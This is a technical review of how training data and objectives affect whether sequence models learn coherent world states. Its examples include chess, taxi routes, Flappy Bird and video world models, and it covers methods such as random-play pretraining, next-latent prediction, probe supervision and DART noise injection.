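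Offline learning without rewards is the closest parallel to learning a world model from moves alone. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025) argues for learning to predict how actions change a compressed description of the state, then planning with those predictions for whatever goal comes later. The data contain only states and actions, and the same agent has to handle several tasks, sometimes in new layouts. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that receive their tasks after training. In one of its benchmarks, a two-legged robot may have to stand, walk, run or flip. Data that show only one of these behaviours well might not be enough for the others.

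### How far the parallel with sequence models goes

Predicting one player's moves resembles copying one policy. That player's own games are ideal data for this, with a concentrability of 1. Correctly predicting every legal continuation is more like preparing for every policy, because a detour or an adversary can introduce any legal move. Shortest routes have infinite concentrability for this purpose because they leave out some legal turns. Random walks have finite concentrability because every legal turn has some chance of appearing, but it can be enormous for long trips.

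The value also depends on what counts as a state. A taxi network that treated every history as a separate state would need an impossible amount of data. With two exits at each corner, there are about 275 billion routes of 38 turns from a single starting point, while the random-walk training set contains 91 million routes. A network that treats histories as the same state when they reach the same corner with the same destination has to distinguish only about 21 million states.

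Chen and Jiang prove a related result for agents that see images of a world with few hidden states. Some data set has a concentrability of at most the number of hidden states times the number of actions, however many different images there are. Coverage helps a network learn the world state, and once the network has learned it, it needs less coverage for everything else. The standard theory leaves out the step of learning the state, because the agent is given the state from the start.

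Concentrability also ignores similarities between states, so a missing state makes the value infinite even if the network has seen thousands of others like it. But Allie, trained only on human chess, played legally in nearly all random positions. A network can therefore still succeed when the value is infinite, although this kind of theory doesn't guarantee it. The parity experiments of Liu and colleagues showed that a low value doesn't guarantee success either.

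Pessimism has no good equivalent for world models. An agent can treat an untried action as bad because it needs only one good action in each state, but a network that treats an untried legal move as illegal has modeled the rules incorrectly. The agent can also avoid what its data doesn't cover, while a chess network can't stop its opponent from playing a move that was missing from the training games.

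## Can a model have both a coherent world state and skilled play?

Some networks come close to having both a coherent world state and skilled play. Allie imitates human chess players and plays legal moves in nearly all random positions, though training it took 91 million games. The large taxi network trained on random walks produces wandering routes, but Beckmann and colleagues got it to take fairly direct ones just by shifting its activations.

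When skilled data are less varied than random data, a developer can train on random play first, change the training objective, or add mistakes to the skilled data. Researchers have measured the effect on the model's world state mainly for new objectives. Nearly all the evidence on the other two options concerns how well the model performs its task.

### Random play first, skilled play second

*PAWN* (Schweich, 2026) presents a chess transformer that first learns only from random legal games and then adapts to human players. It is one developer's personal project, and nobody has audited it.

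The current networks have about 9, 35 and 67 million parameters. Schweich's *PAWN-Base* (2026) describes the middle one, which was trained on 51.2 million random games. The network's top choice is legal 99.996% of the time. In 98.97% of test games, all its choices for one side were legal, although it predicted each move from the actual moves so far, not from its own earlier choices. When the player to move is in check, 99.1% of its choices are legal. Allie, which is ten times larger, made legal choices 96.6% of the time when in check in random games, but such games were less like its training data.

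A linear probe reads castling rights correctly 99.3% of the time but the contents of squares only 91.8% of the time, which is about five wrong squares per board. The probe may miss part of what the network represents. The network may also represent several squares with uncertainty and still play legally, because its top choice only has to be a move whose legality doesn't depend on those squares.

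To adapt an earlier version of this network to human play, Schweich, in *Adapter Methods*, froze its 35.8 million weights and inserted small trainable networks, called adapters, into every layer. Each one changes the activations $x$ to

$$x + U\,g(Dx),$$

where $D$ compresses $x$ to a few numbers, $g$ is a nonlinear function and $U$ expands the result again. $U$ starts at zero, so the adapted network initially behaves exactly like the original.

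With 524,000 adapter weights, the network trained on random games predicted 42.2% of human players' moves, compared with 30.9% for a transformer with 529,000 weights trained from scratch. This shows that features learned from random games help predict human moves, but not that random games are a better start than human ones, because the adapted network has nearly 70 times as many weights in total. A fairer comparison would train a full-sized network on the human games from the start. The 42.2% seems to come from adapting the network on a million human games. With 100,000, it predicted 39.3%.

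The experiment also does not show whether the adapted network still tracks the board. During training and testing, a chess program removed all illegal moves from the network's options, so the network could neither make an illegal move nor learn to avoid one. The adapters leave the original weights unchanged but alter the activations passed to later layers. Running the legal-move tests and probes again without removing illegal moves would settle this.

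*Mixture of Masters* (2026) fine-tuned a chess network from Karvonen on the games of individual grandmasters. Every fine-tuned network scored better against Stockfish than the original, but removing illegal moves from their options added 11 to 15 percentage points more. Illegal moves were therefore still lowering their scores substantially, which is some reason for concern whether or not fine-tuning had made the problem worse.

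Outside games, *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) first trained language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on sequences generated by formal languages and simple algorithms. Devoting only 0.1 to 0.3% of the training to these sequences gave significantly better results on ordinary text, code and informal mathematics than standard training. The study measured task performance, and its later training data were broad, so it provides little evidence about whether a world state survives training on a narrow set of expert games.

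*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) compared two ways of training language models to choose the best move in a game, starting either from scratch or from a model that had already learned to choose legal moves. But the models received the current board as input, so they never had to track it.

### Predicting the next internal state

A different objective can make a network keep track of the state without changing its data. Teoh and colleagues call theirs next-latent prediction. It works as follows:

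1. The transformer reads the sequence up to token $t$ and predicts the next token from its last-layer activations, $h_t$, as usual.
2. A small second network receives only $h_t$ and the token that actually came next, and predicts the transformer's next activations, $h_{t+1}$.
3. Training penalises the difference between this prediction and the real $h_{t+1}$. It treats the real $h_{t+1}$ as fixed, which discourages the transformer from making its activations trivially easy to predict.
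4. The second network continues from its own predictions for up to $d$ steps. Another penalty applies if the predicted activations would give different next-token probabilities from the real ones.

The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} + \lambda_h\,\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d} \ell\big(h_{t+i}, \hat h_{t+i}\big) + \lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $\hat h$ is a predicted activation vector, $\ell$ measures the difference, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the penalty on next-token probabilities and the $\lambda$s set the weights. After training, the transformer works without the second network.

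An ordinary transformer can leave information at earlier tokens and look it up when needed. The second network can't look back, so $h_t$ must contain what is needed to predict $h_{t+1}$, which must contain what is needed to predict $h_{t+2}$, and so on. Teoh and colleagues prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, $h_t$ contains everything in the history that helps predict the rest of the sequence.

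The theorem has two limits. First, it allows $h_t$ to contain other information, so two routes to the same corner can still produce different activations. Second, the information that helps predict the rest of a sequence depends on the data. For the expert on the three-by-three grid who always goes horizontally first, the number of blocks left in each direction is enough to predict the rest of the route. Next-latent prediction on that expert's routes would favour those two numbers rather than the car's position on the map.

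Teoh and colleagues tested the method on the random taxi walks. It raised the compression score, as described earlier. It also raised the share of valid routes from 85% to 95% when there were random detours at 75% of turns. Training the network to predict eight tokens ahead also gave 95% but barely changed the compression score. Beckmann and colleagues then examined the internals of the ordinary and next-latent networks trained on the same walks.

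| Measurement | Ordinary | Next-latent |
|---|---|---|
| Next intersection found by street probes | 81.9% | 94.8% |
| Intersections with exactly the right legal moves | 96.9% | 99.0% |
| Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Intersections where teleportation works in most scenes | 88.5% | 87.1% |
| Adversarial detours, 75% of turns | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| Compression | 0.523 | 0.556 |

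The clearest gain is in the streets. Beckmann and colleagues point out that this fits the objective, because the street determines the next intersection. The next-latent network also loses track of its position about half as often on the map-drawing trips. But its position was already easy to read, and its success with adversarial detours barely changed. Because there is only one network of each kind, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

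These results show what a new objective adds when the training data already cover the streets. Zhong and colleagues tried a similar objective on shortest routes, and it helped only slightly.

A new training objective can help more with goal-directed data when the prompt supplies the information that the data leaves out. In one of Teoh and colleagues' tasks, a graph has a central node with several arms, and the network has to write the path from the centre to the end of one arm. The prompt lists all the connections, but the training answers include only correct paths. Given the first step, the network can find each later one by looking up the next connection. Ordinary training rewards this shortcut, and the network often doesn't learn to choose the first step. Networks trained with next-latent prediction solved nearly 100% of graphs at all three sizes tested.

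Next-latent prediction had mixed effects on task performance. It raised accuracy from 33.1% to 58.7% on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. In language models with 1.3 billion parameters, it raised the average score on standard tests only from 58.82% to 59.21% and made next-token prediction slightly worse.

### Training with probes

If the true state is available during training, the objective can include it directly. Zahorodnii (2025), in *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, tried this with Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes. A recurrent network received the distances to the nearest obstacles in 180 directions, compressed to eight numbers, and had to predict the next observation. A linear probe learned alongside it to read the bird's height, speed and angle from the network's memory. The loss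 was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\sum_{k,t}(W_k r_t - f_{k,t})^2,$$

where $r_t$ is the memory at time $t$, $f_{k,t}$ is the true value of feature $k$, and $W_k$ contains the probe's weights. Because the probe's error also changes the network, the two develop together.

The training data came from an expert player that acted at random 1% of the time. Giving the probe more weight improved the prediction of observations, even at $\lambda = 64$, and helped about as much as doubling the network's size. Features that the probe had not trained on also became easier to read than in an untrained network, but they were no easier to read when the network was trained without the probe.

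Zahorodnii also had the network continue from its own predictions, without further input from the game. With the probe, errors grew more slowly while the bird was between pipes, but not while it was passing through them. The results were similar whether an expert or a random player controlled the bird.

In chess, Balogh and Jelasity's joint probe made the board much easier to read from the networks' activations but hardly changed how often they played legal moves. Training on all legal moves helped or hurt, depending on the games. These results may differ from those in Flappy Bird because that game's next observation depends directly on the bird's height and speed, while a chess network can represent the board in one part of its activations and choose its move using another. Zahorodnii suggests using the probe only early in training, which would reduce the need for labels, but did not test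 this.

### Mistakes followed by expert corrections

Another option is to add random noise to an expert's actions during demonstrations, as *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) does. The expert then has to correct the resulting errors, so the data include corrections that the learner can imitate. DAgger gets such corrections by letting the learner make the mistakes, which can be dangerous with a real robot.

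The noise should resemble the learner's own errors. DART trains a learner on the first demonstrations and compares its action with the expert's in each recorded state. If $e_t$ is the difference at step $t$, the noise has covariance

$$\hat\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac1T\sum_{t} e_t e_t^\top\right],$$

scaled to match a guess about the final learner's total error. A learner that steers badly but brakes well therefore leads to noisy steering and steady braking in the next demonstrations. DART then retrains the learner on all the data and repeats the process.

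During data collection on a simulated humanoid, DART's noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5%, while the policies that DAgger ran earned 80% less than the expert. Four people used DART to teach a real robot to reach an object behind clutter, and the robot did 62% better on average than with ordinary behavior cloning. Laskey and colleagues measured only task performance.

They note that noise doesn't help a learner that has enough data and can copy the expert perfectly, because such a learner never leaves the expert's path. That exception doesn't apply to recovering the world state, because a detour takes even a perfect copy off the path.

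For taxi routes, the equivalent would be to force an occasional wrong turn and then compute the shortest route from wherever the car ended up. The correct continuation would then depend on where the wrong turn led, so a rule that only counts turns would start to make errors in training. Vafa and colleagues' noisy shortest routes did not help, but those were generated by varying the street lengths and contained few wrong turns.

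A sequence model needs one change to this method. DART trains the learner on the action the expert intended, even when noise changed it, but next-token training would normally use the changed move as the target. If 10% of moves are chosen uniformly at random from 30 legal ones, the best prediction assigns a probability of about 90.3% to the expert's move and 0.3% to each of the others. The expert's move is still the top choice, but a model that samples from its predictions would make a bad move almost 10% of the time. Keeping the random moves in the input but leaving them out of the loss would avoid this. The model would lose some direct evidence that those moves are legal, but it would still have to track the positions they led to.

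### How much random data to mix in

Baldwin's Othello experiment is the closest test of how much randomness a model needs to learn the rules. Making a fifth of the training moves random was enough for the network to play legally in nearly all random positions. But the players' other moves only favoured one corner, so the experiment doesn't show how much the random moves would reduce the model's skill.

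Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, compared sources of data for a model that predicts video frames from earlier frames and actions. They trained the model on 200 simulated tasks, fine-tuned copies with 50 recorded attempts per task from different sources, and tested the copies on ten new tasks. Prediction quality is the improvement, in decibels, over repeating the last frame. The planning score, from 0 to 1, measures how well a planner does when it uses the model to choose actions.

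| Added data | Prediction quality | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 | 0.276 |
| Random actions | 2.66 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 3.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert | 2.84 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 3.89 | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | 4.02 | 0.390 |

The combined data gave the best results, but they also contained several times as many attempts, so the gain may not come from the mixture. Random data were almost as good as expert data for predicting frames, even though the test consisted of expert and human play. For planning, random data were much worse than expert data and gave a lower score than no fine-tuning, possibly because the planner also needs to predict rewards, which random actions seldom earn. Each score averages only three attempts per task, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

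The curiosity data came from choosing actions whose outcomes the model seemed least able to predict. This data gave about 90% of the expert's planning score without requiring an expert, which suggests that targeted exploration is a better supplement than purely random actions.

Random data can also be a poor starting point for learning a skill. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) first trained language models to predict the effects of moves in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and then used reinforcement learning to teach them to solve it. After reinforcement learning, the models performed substantially worse if the first stage had used random moves instead of their own. Boxes can't be pulled, so random pushes soon make a puzzle unsolvable. But the random data also had one fixed sentence in place of the model's reasoning, which could explain part of the difference.

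Atari games have a similar problem, because random play never reaches the later stages. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) therefore reduced the randomness during data collection. At step $i$ of 100,000, the agent acted at random with probability

$$p_i = 1 - \frac{\log_{10}(1+i)}{5}.$$

This falls to 40% after 1,000 steps and 20% after 10,000, and averages only about 9%.

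*Simulation Distillation* (2026), a robotics paper, handles the data requirements of the world model and the policy separately. Its training data combine an expert's actions with those of earlier, weaker versions of the policy, with bursts of noise added. The paper describes these departures from expert behaviour as critical for training the world model. It also labels the expert's actions so that the policy can imitate only those.

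Even a small share of random turns might be enough for the taxi networks to learn the streets. The shortest-route set contains about 110 million turns, or an average of 24,000 per intersection. If 1% were random, each intersection would have about 240 random turns on average, or 120 per exit at a typical intersection, though quiet streets would get fewer. About half of the random turns would match the shortest route, so only about a sixth of routes would contain a wrong turn. Long series of detours would still be rare, so the networks might learn the streets but lose track of their location after repeated wrong turns.
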